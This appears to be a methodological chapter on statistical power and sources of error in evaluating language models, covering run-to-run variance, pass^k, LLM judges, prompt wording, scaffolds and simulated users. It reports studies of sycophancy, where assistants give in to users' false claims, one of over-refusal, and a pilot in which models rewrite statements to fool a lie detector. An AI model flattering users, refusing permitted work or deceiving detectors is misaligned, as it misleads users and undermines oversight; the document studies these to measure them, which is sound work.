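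*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested whether the size and layout of an instruction file affect how often a coding agent follows one of its rules. The power analysis used simr, an R package that repeatedly simulates data from a mixed model and refits the model to each simulated dataset. With 50 runs per condition, power to detect a 10-point change was 99% for contradictory instructions and for the position of the rule, 82% for splitting the instructions over several files, and 70% for file size.

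The model has random intercepts for runs and for the five coding tasks but no random slopes. McMillan treats task as a random effect so that conclusions "generalise across tasks", but random intercepts alone can't achieve this. If the effect of file size varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, a t-test on the five tasks' average effects would have about 40% power to detect a 10-point effect, even with unlimited runs. There is some reason to expect such variation, because a different effect seemed to vary between tasks in the study. In one task, compliance fell steeply as the agent wrote more code, while in another it showed no consistent decline.

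Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, shows how strongly power depends on what the analyst pools. The study counts the brands that language models name when users ask for recommendations. One simulation pools eight prompts and three models in each test, and the other compares two conditions for a single prompt and model. Effsizes are given as Cliff's δ, the probability that a random answer from one condition names more brands than a random answer from the other, minus the probability that it names fewer.

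| Runs per condition | Effect | Pooled over 24 cells | Single cell (Mann-Whitney) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Medium (0.33) | 97% | 5–10% |
| 5 | Large (0.474) | 100% | 15–19% |
| 10 | Medium (0.33) | 100% | 22–32% |
| 10 | Large (0.474) | 100% | 43–63% |

The pooled test has higher power because it has 24 times as many answers. A reader who applied its figure of 97% at five runs to an audit of a single prompt would greatly overestimate the audit's power, and Żatuchin calls the pooled figures an upper bound. Neither column gives generalisation power, because the pooled figures assume the same effect for every prompt and the single-cell figures support only a claim about one prompt.

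The single-cell simulation is more carefully checked than the other one. It uses 20,000 repetitions per figure instead of 200, and it includes a case with no effect. In that case, with five runs per condition, the Mann-Whitney test rejected the null hypothesis only 1% to 4% of the time, which explains part of its low power.

These single-cell figures replace earlier ones that Żatuchin had to withdraw. No code in the project could reproduce the old power values. Part of the analysis had also used artificial data by mistake, because a later step in the program overwrote the study's files with generated numbers. Teams should keep artificial and real data in separate files and save the code and random seed behind every power figure.

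Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, used a pilot to plan their study. People and language models tried to fool a lie-detection program by rewriting true statements to sound false or false ones to sound true. The researchers simulated a test of whether the gap between people and models depended on the direction of the rewriting. They took the variances from 386 pilot attempts and generated 1,000 data sets for each design.

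One set of simulations kept the pilot's topics and 152 statements and varied the number of attempts per statement. Power was 76% with 304 attempts, 93% with 456 and 97% with 608. Another set used 262 statements and let the number of topics vary. Its power was 96% with 524 attempts, almost the same as with 608 attempts on 152 statements. One would expect this from a model with only random intercepts, in which the effect is the same for every statement, so new statements have no special advantage over more attempts on existing ones.

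Pfründer and colleagues took two precautions that other teams could copy. They confirmed that the false positive rate was near 5% when the effect was zero, and they repeated the simulations with the pilot effect reduced to 75%, 50% and 25%, in case the pilot had overestimated it. With the pilot's statements, 608 attempts were enough for 80% power at 75% of the pilot effect, and 1,216 were enough at 50%. No design they tried reached 80% power at 25%.

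They then collected 660 attempts but had to exclude 24% of them, more than expected, which left 501. They also analysed the results at the 1% significance level, although the simulations had used 5%. By the normal approximation, the stricter level lowers power from roughly 95% to 85% for the full pilot effect, and from about 75% to a little over 50% for an effect three quarters as large. The observed effect was so large that neither the exclusions nor the stricter level mattered.

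## What variation between repeated conversations tells a deployer

A team estimating how often A gives in on average can treat variation between repeated conversations as noise and average it out with enough repeats. But for a company that deploys A, this variation is a property of the product, because it determines whether a user who gets a sound answer today will get one again tomorrow.

Suppose two more systems, C and D, each give in to users in 30% of conversations. C always gives in on 30% of false claims and never on the rest. D gives in with 30% probability on every false claim.

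If each user raises one claim in five separate conversations, 30% of C's users will see at least one failure, compared with 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of D's. The table gives the same calculation for A and B, assuming their rates follow the beta distributions from the simulation procedure.

| Conversations about the same claim | C | D | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| 5 | 30% | 83% | 57% | 51% |
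| 20 | 30% | >99% | 74% | 75% |

The 10-point gap between A and B in the share of users who see a failure shrinks to about 6 points after five conversations and disappears by 20, because B's failures are spread over more of the claims. A still produces 50% more failures in total. A company whose users repeatedly ask the same question therefore needs to decide whether it cares more about the total number of failures or the number of users who see at least one.

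C and D have the same average rate, but either can be the worse choice. If a single wrong answer about a drug dose can injure someone, D puts far more people at risk. If users can check an answer and ask again, C is worse, because 30% of them will never get a correct one.

### Testing, blocking, retrying and reproducing

One conversation per claim is enough to find every tested claim on which C fails. For D, a pass does little to predict the result of the next conversation. This matters most when engineers check a repair. If the repair did nothing, D will still pass five reruns in a row 17% of the time on a claim it failed before. Engineers need nine passes in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

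A company can also block known problem areas, for example by sending certain claims to a human. Blocking the 30% of claims on which C fails removes all of its failures. With D, blocking any 30% of claims removes 30% of the failures and leaves the failure rate on the rest unchanged. A is in between, since its worst 30% of claims account for about 70% of its failures, and blocking them would lower the rate on the rest to about 13%. But the benchmark shows only which of its own claims cause failures, so the company would have to find out what those claims have in common before it could block new ones.

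Retries work the other way round. If the company can detect a failure and start a new conversation, the share of claims that fail twice is 9% for D but still 30% for C. The probability that a second conversation fails, given that the first one did, is

μ + (1 − μ)ρ

where μ is the average failure rate and ρ is the intraclass correlation. This gives 60% for A and 40% for B, so one retry would lower A's failure rate from 30% to 18% and B's from 20% to 8%.

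The same formula gives the chance of reproducing a reported incident. An engineer who reruns the claim once will see the failure again every time with C, 60% of the time with A and 30% of the time with D. If the failure rate for that claim is 5%, the engineer has a 77% chance of not seeing the failure in five reruns, so being unable to reproduce an incident is weak evidence that the user was mistaken.

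*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also argues that a fixed, identifiable set of failures allows targeted debugging and safe deployment with guardrails, while unpredictable failures do not. It adds that inconsistency can be unfair, as when an airline's agent approves the same refund request in three attempts out of five and so treats customers in identical circumstances differently. This can damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims.

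### Does within-cell variance only restate the rate?

For a single scenario, within-cell variance adds no information beyond the failure rate, because a yes-or-no outcome with failure rate p has variance p(1 − p). If A gives in 30% of the time on one claim, for example, the variance there is 0.21.

The average rate over scenarios doesn't determine the within-cell variance. C, A and D all have an average rate of 30%, but their within-cell variances are 0, 0.12 and 0.21 respectively.

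The objection does show that the underlying information is the distribution of rates across scenarios, and that within-cell variance is only one summary of it. Suppose a system gives in 60% of the time on half of all claims and never on the others. It has the same average rate, between-scenario variance and within-cell variance as A. But there is no claim on which it nearly always gives in, and after five conversations about one claim, 49% of its users have seen it give in at least once, compared with 57% for A.

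Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measurement, in response to a related objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. But they point out that current models are far from always right on realistic tasks, and they expect new benchmarks to keep getting harder as models improve.

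### What to report

A report is most informative when it gives the number of scenarios with no failures in R conversations, the number with one, and so on up to R. Readers can calculate every other measure in this section from this distribution.

The share of mixed cells is the share of scenarios in which a system sometimes passed and sometimes failed. It is easy to understand, but it rises with the number of conversations per cell, R. For system A, it would be about 24% with two conversations per cell, 49% with five and 72% with 20. The share therefore can't be interpreted without knowing R, or compared between benchmarks that use different values of R.

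A third measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for simulated customer service, where consistency matters more than an occasional success. For A, pass^5 is 43%, meaning that 43% of users meet no failure in five conversations about a claim. The older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits tasks such as programming, where automatic tests can identify the successful attempt.

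If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the unbiased estimate of pass^k for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the share of all groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. With seven successes in ten attempts and k = 5, the estimate is 21/252, or about 8%. Raising the observed success rate to the power k instead gives 17%, and this method is too high on average. With five attempts per task, this method's estimate of D's pass^5 would average about 31%, when the true value is 17%.

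*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, shows that the two measures can rank models differently. In one of its settings, three models attempted each of 25 tasks eight times.

| Model | Tasks never passed | Mixed | Always passed | pass^2 | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 6 | 19 | 0 | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| Opus | 8 | 11 | 6 | 33% | 24% | 68% |
| Grok | 5 | 19 | 1 | 16% | 4% | 80% |

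Opus has the highest pass^8 and the lowest pass@8. A bank that acts on the first result would prefer Opus, while one with staff who can check results and try again might prefer Grok. However, the pass@8 figures differ by only one to three of the 25 tasks, which could easily be chance. *Bank-World* notes that pass^k predicts the success of k new attempts only if attempts at a task are independent and the configuration stays fixed. An unannounced update by the provider would break the second condition.

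Benchmarks that define pass^k do not always use it as their main metric. *AssetOpsBench* (2025) chose it for industrial maintenance, where retries are impractical, but by default reports pass^1, the ordinary success rate. Yao and colleagues also compare agents mainly by pass^1.

Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where p̂ is the observed success rate. This equals 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), so it is within-cell variance on a reversed scale. At the true rates, it is 1 for C, 0.52 for A and 0.16 for D. The measure has two weaknesses:

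- It uses the uncorrected variance of a small sample, so it makes systems look too consistent. With the five runs per task that Rabanser and colleagues use, A would score about 0.62 and D about 0.33.
- It is not independent of accuracy, although they intend their metrics to be. A system that fails 5% of the time on every task scores 0.81, well above D, but its failures are no more concentrated in particular tasks.

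### Stable averages and unstable scenarios

A benchmark's average can stay nearly the same between reruns even when many individual results change. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this for FIGS, their sycophancy benchmark, in which a simulated user talks with an assistant for ten turns. They ran 100 sycophancy scenarios three times with each of three assistants. Each assistant's overall rate of sycophancy varied by only 3 to 5 percentage points across the repeats, and the ranking of the assistants never changed. However, only 49% to 62% of scenarios received the same verdict all three times.

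These results are consistent with each other. With three repeats, the probability that a cell is mixed is 3p(1 − p), which is three times the within-cell variance. A mixed share of 38% to 51% therefore implies a variance of 0.13 to 0.17, a little above A's 0.12. If the scenarios vary independently, most of the changes cancel out in the overall rate. Pulipaka and colleagues calculated that this rate should then have a standard deviation of 3.6 to 4.1 points, and the observed spread was no larger.

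FIGS also scores whether a model acknowledges the user's feelings appropriately. When the conversations were repeated, failure rates on this score across 100 scenarios changed by 4 to 11 points, and 52% to 83% of scenarios kept the same verdict.

Another language model, the auditor, then compared the transcripts in pairs. It found that only 2% of pairs were essentially the same conversation. In 38% of the sycophancy pairs, it judged that the assistant's relevant behaviour differed. For example, the assistant held its position in one conversation and abandoned it in the other. In another 35%, the conversations took different paths but the assistant's behaviour was the same.

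The 38% is the auditor's opinion of the behaviour, whereas the judge that scores the benchmark gave different verdicts in 29% of the sycophancy pairs. The verdicts differed in only 37% of the pairs where the auditor saw different behaviour, and in 25% of the others. Some of the behavioural differences were presumably too small to turn a pass into a failure, and inconsistency in the judge may explain some of the changed verdicts.

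The auditor attributed 69% of the divergence between conversations to the simulated user and 21% to the assistant, so the unstable verdicts do not reflect only the assistant's randomness. The variation still matters to a deployer, because real users also argue differently from one day to the next. To reproduce a particular failure, an engineer should replay the user's original messages rather than have a simulator generate new ones.

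Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, found a similar pattern for a coding agent. They combined 16 scenarios with two simulated users, one neutral and one mildly hostile, and ran all 32 combinations five times with the model GLM-5.1. The overall quality index averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.9 between runs. The automatic checks of the finished work were much less stable:

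| Runs passed out of 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario-user combinations | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

Sixteen of the 32 combinations were mixed, which is too many to fit Podivilov and colleagues' description of the variance as concentrated in a small set of unstable points. The failure rate was 27.5%, and the counts give a within-cell variance of about 0.13, so this agent is a close real counterpart to A. It passed all five runs in 47% of combinations and at least one run in 97%, so a deployer who can verify the work and retry would get much better results than one who can't.

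Instability depends on the task. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that play a person act on that person's traits, for instance by ordering vegan food for a vegan. It ran two models three times on 2,460 tasks. The pass rate on each type of interface had a standard deviation of at most 2 points across runs, while two runs of the same task agreed 74% to 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.46 to 0.47 in chat and 0.63 to 0.75 on websites and in desktop applications. For repeats of one system, kappa is nearly the same as the intraclass correlation, so the chat result is close to A's 0.43.

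In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, 432 configurations of an agent attempted each of four scientific tasks five times. The share of configurations that finished in time in only some of their runs ranged from 18% on an astronomy quiz to 72% on predicting how RNA folds, so the share measured on one kind of task is a poor guide to the share on another. Among serious attempts, about 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration.

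Better models are not necessarily more consistent between runs. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years on two agent benchmarks and found low outcome consistency throughout. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task.

### Repeats needed to describe one scenario

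Finding out how a system behaves in one scenario takes far more repeats than estimating its average across scenarios. The table shows how likely a given number of conversations is to reveal that a cell is mixed. The last row gives the highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence, with seeing no failures.

| | 5 conversations | 20 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed cell revealed, true rate 30% | 83% | >99% | >99% |
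| Mixed cell revealed, true rate 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% |
| Mixed cell revealed, true rate 1% | 5% | 18% | 45% |
| Highest rate compatible with no failures | 45% | 14% | 5% |

Twenty conversations without a failure don't rule out a failure rate of almost one in seven. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, ran each of its 507 tasks 20 times, which is more than most benchmarks do, but a perfect record on a task would still leave this much doubt about that task. The usual standard error doesn't reflect this uncertainty because it is zero when every run has the same outcome. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that this does not establish a true probability of exactly zero or one.

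Most teams don't need a precise rate for every scenario. To estimate pass^5 they need at least five conversations per cell, but they can make the estimate more precise by adding scenarios. With 200 scenarios and five conversations in each, the standard error of A's pass^5 is about 3.5 percentage points. The roughly 15 conversations per cell that suit a $20 scenario are more than enough.

The exceptions are scenarios where a single failure would be serious, such as a user insisting on a dangerous drug dose. These may justify 60 conversations or several hundred. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes 299 conversations without a failure. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly suggests extra runs where results vary or mistakes have greater consequences. It also advises setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin.

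### Lowering the temperature changes the system

A deployer who sets the sampling temperature to zero to avoid these repeats is testing a different system from the one users will meet at the normal temperature, because temperature is one of the system's settings.

Lowering the temperature can change a model's average score as well as the variation in its answers. In another version of Miller's true/false test, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions between one third and 1. Its average accuracy is 67%, but at temperature zero, where it always gives its likelier answer, it scores 75%.

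The effect on the four systems would be larger if giving in depended on a single such choice. D would never give in at temperature zero, because holding firm is its more likely response to every claim. A benchmark run at that setting would record no failures for a system that fails in 30% of conversations at its normal temperature. C's rate would not change. A would give in on about 26% of claims and B on about 10%, so the gap between them would grow from 10 points to 16. Real conversations involve many choices in sequence, so the effect would be harder to predict.

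Rabanser and colleagues used temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it, and attributed the remaining variation to causes such as rounding differences and changes in server load. They acknowledge that their results may overestimate reliability for agents that need a higher temperature to perform at their best.

A team should therefore test at the settings the company will use. If the company controls the temperature, it may well lower it in deployment. Failures would then probably be easier to reproduce and block, but retries would help less, because a system that fails once on a claim would be more likely to fail on it again.

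## Judges, prompts and simulated users as further sources of error

Adding scenarios reduces only errors that vary between scenarios. Suppose models A and B both give in to users 30% of the time, but the judge misses 5% of A's concessions and 15% of B's, perhaps because B words them more vaguely. The measured rates then average 28.5% and 25.5%, so B looks 3 points better. With five conversations per cell, this false difference would be statistically significant about 30% of the time with 200 scenarios and almost every time with 2,000.

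Faulty scoring software can have the same effect. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) audited 4,320 runs on τ-bench. The benchmark's scoring function carries out the correct solution to find out what the database should look like after a task, and never undoes it. This doesn't affect τ-bench's own program, but Chen's program scored each run after the correct solution had been carried out, so it read that solution's results instead of the agent's. Fixing this lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents lost between 24 and 34 percentage points, and a different agent came first.

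### Adding the judge to the variance formula

A judge that is equally strict with both systems has little effect on a comparison, because its strictness mostly cancels out. What matters is the system-by-judge variance, γ²_J, which is how much the measured difference between A and B changes from judge to judge. If J judges each score every conversation and the team averages their scores, the variance of the mean difference is

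(ω² + 0.24/R) / N + γ²_J / J

Neither N nor R appears in the last term. (A judge may also favour a system in certain scenarios only, but that part of the error does shrink as scenarios are added.)

Suppose the measured difference varies across judges with a standard deviation of 5 points, so γ²_J is 0.0025. The table shows the power to detect the true difference of 10 points with five conversations per cell.

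| Scenarios | 1 judge | 3 judges | 5 judges | Judges all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22% | 28% | 30% | 33% |
| 200 | 45% | 80% | 90% | >99% |
| 2,000 | 51% | 92% | 99% | >99% |

With 20 scenarios, the choice of scenarios limits power far more than the judge does. Above 35 scenarios, a single judge is the larger source of error, and adding a second judge is usually a better use of the budget than adding scenarios.

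Asking the same judge again adds little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) had seven open-weight models decide ten times per item whether an answer matched a reference. On a balanced set of 150 items, ten ratings from one model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Even independent ratings would not remove a judge's lasting preference for one system. The shares of variance that Bogavelli and colleagues attributed to the judge for voice agents do not include such a preference, because they measure only how much one judge's scores vary between repeats.

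### The ceiling under a single judge

*Ask Which, Not How Good* measured system-by-judge variance with about 350,000 judgments. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) on a scale from 0 to 5, three times per answer. The questions came from three public benchmarks and from a set chosen because systems had scored very differently on it.

The study expresses its results as reliability, the share of the variance in systems' average scores that reflects true differences between them. With one judge and unlimited questions, reliability approaches

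σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj)

where σ²_s is the variance between systems and σ²_sj is the system-by-judge variance for one system's score. For a typical pair of systems, γ²_J is twice σ²_sj. The ceiling depends heavily on which judges the study admits. Three of the nine were unusual: a deliberately weak model, an old one, and a duplicate of another judge reached through a different provider. The study's main results use the other six.

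| Questions from | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 (nine / six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 | 25 / 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 7 / 3 |
| Set chosen to separate systems | 0.75 | 0.93 | 2 / 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 | 2 / 1 |

The last column assumes 30 questions. A conventional target is 0.8. The six-judge ceiling for MT-Bench is 0.798 before rounding, so a single judge would just miss that target even with unlimited questions.

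Better scoring instructions can help as much as adding judges. When the judges used MT-Bench's template, 1–10 scale and reference answers, the ceiling on matched material rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. Open-weight judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family, so several models from one developer are less independent than the same number from different developers.

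The study also compares published improvements with a "minimum detectable difference". For MT-Bench's usual 80 questions and one judge, this is 0.54 points, and all 17 published MT-Bench improvements it collected were smaller. The threshold is 1.96 standard errors, so a true difference of that size would reach significance only half the time. The true difference would have to be 0.77 points for 80% power. But the threshold allows for disagreement between judges, so some of the 17 improvements may be real for the judge each paper used.

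The service that passed requests to the judges stored and reused their replies, so 99.8% of the repeated judgments were initially exact copies of earlier ones. This made the judges look almost perfectly consistent. The researcher noticed only because the program had logged an identifier for every response. Any team that repeats judgments should check these identifiers.

### Pairwise scoring

The ceiling almost disappears when judges choose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. In a smaller experiment, *Ask Which, Not How Good* had four judges compare each system's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The ceiling for 11 systems was 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1). However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so each comparison has to run in both orders.

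The study concludes that one judge is enough for pairwise scoring. That may be true for ranking systems as different as the ones it tested, which ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini, but the result does not show that one judge is enough to compare two similar systems. The system-by-judge variance was 0.0011, so the gap between two systems would vary between judges with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.0011), or 4.7 points. This is close to the 5 points assumed for A and B. With one judge, even if the number of questions were unlimited, a gap would have to exceed about 9 points to be significant for judges in general. The median published improvement in win rate was 7 points.

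*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) gives a stronger reason for doubt. Five judges compared 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models. Although the judges scored the pairs in both orders, the correlation between a judge's ranking of nine systems and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.

Human votes showed a clear winner in 23 pairs of systems. Two of the LLM judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each agreed with the humans on 22 of them. The third, GPT-6 Luna, found a significant winner in only 14, and half of those were wrong. The first two judges usually needed only 25 verdicts per pair to recover the human preference, but even with up to 100 verdicts, Luna did not reliably recover it for 16 of the 23 pairs.

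A majority vote of all five judges reached a correlation of 0.78, lower than the best single judges. Combining judges limits the effect of a bad judge when a team doesn't know which one is bad, but it can also perform worse than a good judge alone.

The term γ²_J/J also assumes that judges' biases are independent. In Han and Kim's data, three judges from different providers all disagreed with the human vote in 15.8% of cases, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Some of the excess must come from odd votes by individual users, but a bias shared by all judges would produce the same pattern, and adding judges would not remove it. In another test in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, going from one judge and 10 texts to nine judges and 50 texts raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised the correlation with expert rankings only from 0.60 to 0.71. To find a shared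 bias, a team needs human labels for a random sample of conversations. It can then use those labels to correct the result with methods such as prediction-powered inference.

### Where the error lies in different tasks

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) proposes a framework, total evaluation error, that splits the variance of an average score between items, judges, prompt wordings and their interactions. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the real uncertainty was two to three times as large as an ordinary analysis would report.

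The best way to spend a budget differed between tasks. On 141 responses from the safety benchmark AILuminate, differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average, and judges' disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording alone contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, but would cost nine times as much. Keeping the original budget and using fewer items but more judges would cut it by only 9%.

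MMLU is a multiple-choice test with an answer key, so it needs no judge. Questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the best plan was to add questions first and vary the wording only when none were left. At large budgets, this plan halved the error compared with using a single wording. But the experiment had only 200 questions, and a team with more would have less reason to vary the wording.

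Messing also shows that more data can make a conclusion less trustworthy. With 2,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, a 95% interval from one judge and one wording contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because the interval had narrowed around that one judge's answer.

These figures describe average scores, and the framework has no system-by-judge term. The 43.8% is therefore a poor guide for comparing A and B, where a judge's general strictness mostly cancels out. That percentage matters much more for a claim about one system's rate, such as whether B stays below a contractual limit of 22%.

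### Prompt wording and scaffolds

Prompt wording adds a similar term, γ²_P/P, where P is the number of wordings tested. Because the prompts are part of systems A and B, the term belongs in the formula only if the claim is about the underlying models rather than the systems.

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three small open-weight models on five benchmarks related to alignment, with up to 48 combinations of prompt template, sampling method, number of examples and scoring method. On every benchmark, some change of settings reversed the order of two models. On XSTest, which measures unnecessary refusals, all six possible rankings of the three models occurred. These results show that reversals exist within a fixed list of settings, so an evaluator could pick settings to favour a model. They do not estimate how often a reasonable choice of settings would mislead.

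Hardy and colleagues estimated this kind of variance for scaffolds, the programs that give agents their tools. They analysed 30,859 runs, almost all from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Many combinations were missing, so they fitted a Bayesian logistic model to the successes and failures.

The ranking of models, as opposed to complete systems, was least reliable on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the ranking's reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similar the model rankings would be under two scaffolds, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found values from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for the lowest estimate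 runs from almost zero to 0.58.

Their pooled model scores did have some predictive value. On four benchmarks outside the analysis, these scores had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with the models' results, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of benchmark scores. But three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models.

In Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, a model's score relative to other models varied between scaffolds with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. For the gap between two models, the standard deviation was 4.9 points. The leaderboard's published intervals separate 4 of 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but none once the intervals allow for differences between scaffolds.

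### Simulated users

The model that plays the user adds a third term, γ²_U/U, where U is the number of user models. Changing that model can shift results considerably. In *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), the same GPT-5.5 agent's average score on 375 tasks ranged from 64% to 80% across seven simulated users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a range from 67% to 76% across four user models. Each experiment tested only one agent, so they can't show how much of the shift would cancel when two agents are compared.

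*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tested four assistants with several user models. Success rates ranged from 13% to 26% with Claude as the user and from 11% to 44% with Qwen, so the gap between the best and worst assistant was 13 points in one case and 33 in the other. The direction of a difference can be more stable than its size:

- *MIMESIS* (2026) compared three ways of training agents and found the same order with all nine user models it tried.
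- In *HAS-Bench* (2026), agents did better when the simulated user could clarify, give feedback and take control. This held for every user model tested, although the size of the gain varied.

This is reassuring for a team that only wants to know whether B gives in less often than A, but it helps less if the team wants to know whether the difference exceeds 2 points.

A simulated user can also favour one system. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, instructed simulated users to excuse one agent's errors and give it warmer feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of three existing methods for checking simulators detected the bias.

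A team can use several user models without running more conversations. If it has planned five conversations per cell, it can run one with each of five user models, which divides γ²_U by five. However, the team can then no longer distinguish differences between user models from ordinary variation between repeats within a single cell.

As with judges, this does not remove a bias that all the models share. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with real users on the same tasks. Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while six of the simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulators also gave more positive feedback and revealed more about themselves, which probably makes them easier to deal with.

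Similar averages can hide such problems. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks on which an agent's success rate averaged 50% with a simulated user. With participants from the United States, it averaged 45%. But with these participants, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and only 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five runs. Part of this discrepancy is probably regression to the mean, because five runs are too few to show that a task is impossible.

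### Fixed or sampled judges and users

As with scenarios, a judge is fixed if a repeat of the benchmark would have to use the same one, and sampled if another suitable judge would do. A company that also uses its benchmark judge to screen live conversations can treat it as fixed, because that judge's verdicts determine what happens to users. A developer that scores every release with the same judge to see whether the score has changed can also treat it as fixed.

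In these cases γ²_J/J drops out of the formula, and 200 scenarios again give more than 99% power for comparing A and B. But the claim has to be narrower, for instance that this version of this judge, with these instructions, detects fewer concessions in B than in A. That is a legitimate result, and others can check it if the report gives the exact version and the provider still offers it. However, the claim would also be true if B conceded as often as A but in vaguer words, which would not benefit users.

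Most readers want to know how the systems behave regardless of which judge scores them, so for them the judges are a sample of possible judges. Researchers choose judges deliberately rather than at random, so Messing formally treats them as fixed. The intervals still include the variance between judges, which makes them too wide for a claim about one particular panel. With only two or three judges, that variance is poorly estimated, so a team should also report each judge's result separately.

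Treating simulated users as fixed is harder to defend, since most systems will talk to people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. It concludes that success with a simulator shows only that the agent can handle that simulator, and that claims about real users need separate tests with people.

### Adding them to a simulation

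To include sampled judges, the team adds a shared shift to the simulation loop:

```
for each artificial benchmark:
    draw J shifts from a normal distribution
        with mean 0 and variance γ²_J
    g = average of the J shifts
    for each of N new scenarios:
        calculate d as before
        d = d + g
    run the planned test on the N values of d
```

The program must draw the shifts once per benchmark. If it drew new ones for every scenario, they would average out and the simulation would understate the error they cause. The program treats user models the same way, drawing U shifts with variance γ²_U. The team leaves the shift out if the judge is fixed and the claim is limited to that judge. It can estimate γ²_J by having several judges score the existing pilot conversations.

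The loop also shows that the usual t-test on the scenario differences no longer works when one judge scores everything. If the true difference is zero, the test gives false positives about 12% of the time with 20 scenarios, 45% with 200 and 80% with 2,000. This happens because the test estimates error only from the variation between scenarios, and g is the same in all of them.

A valid test for sampled judges needs at least two judges. The analyst first averages the judges' scores and calculates the squared standard error across scenarios as before. The analyst then calculates the overall difference between A and B for each judge and divides the variance of these differences by the number of judges, J. The sum of the two results is the squared standard error for the test, and it slightly overstates the uncertainty.

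The threshold also has to rise above 1.96 when there are few judges, because the variance between judges is then estimated imprecisely. With 200 scenarios and three judges, the higher threshold lowers power from the 80% in the table to about 60%, and the team would need five judges to exceed 80%.
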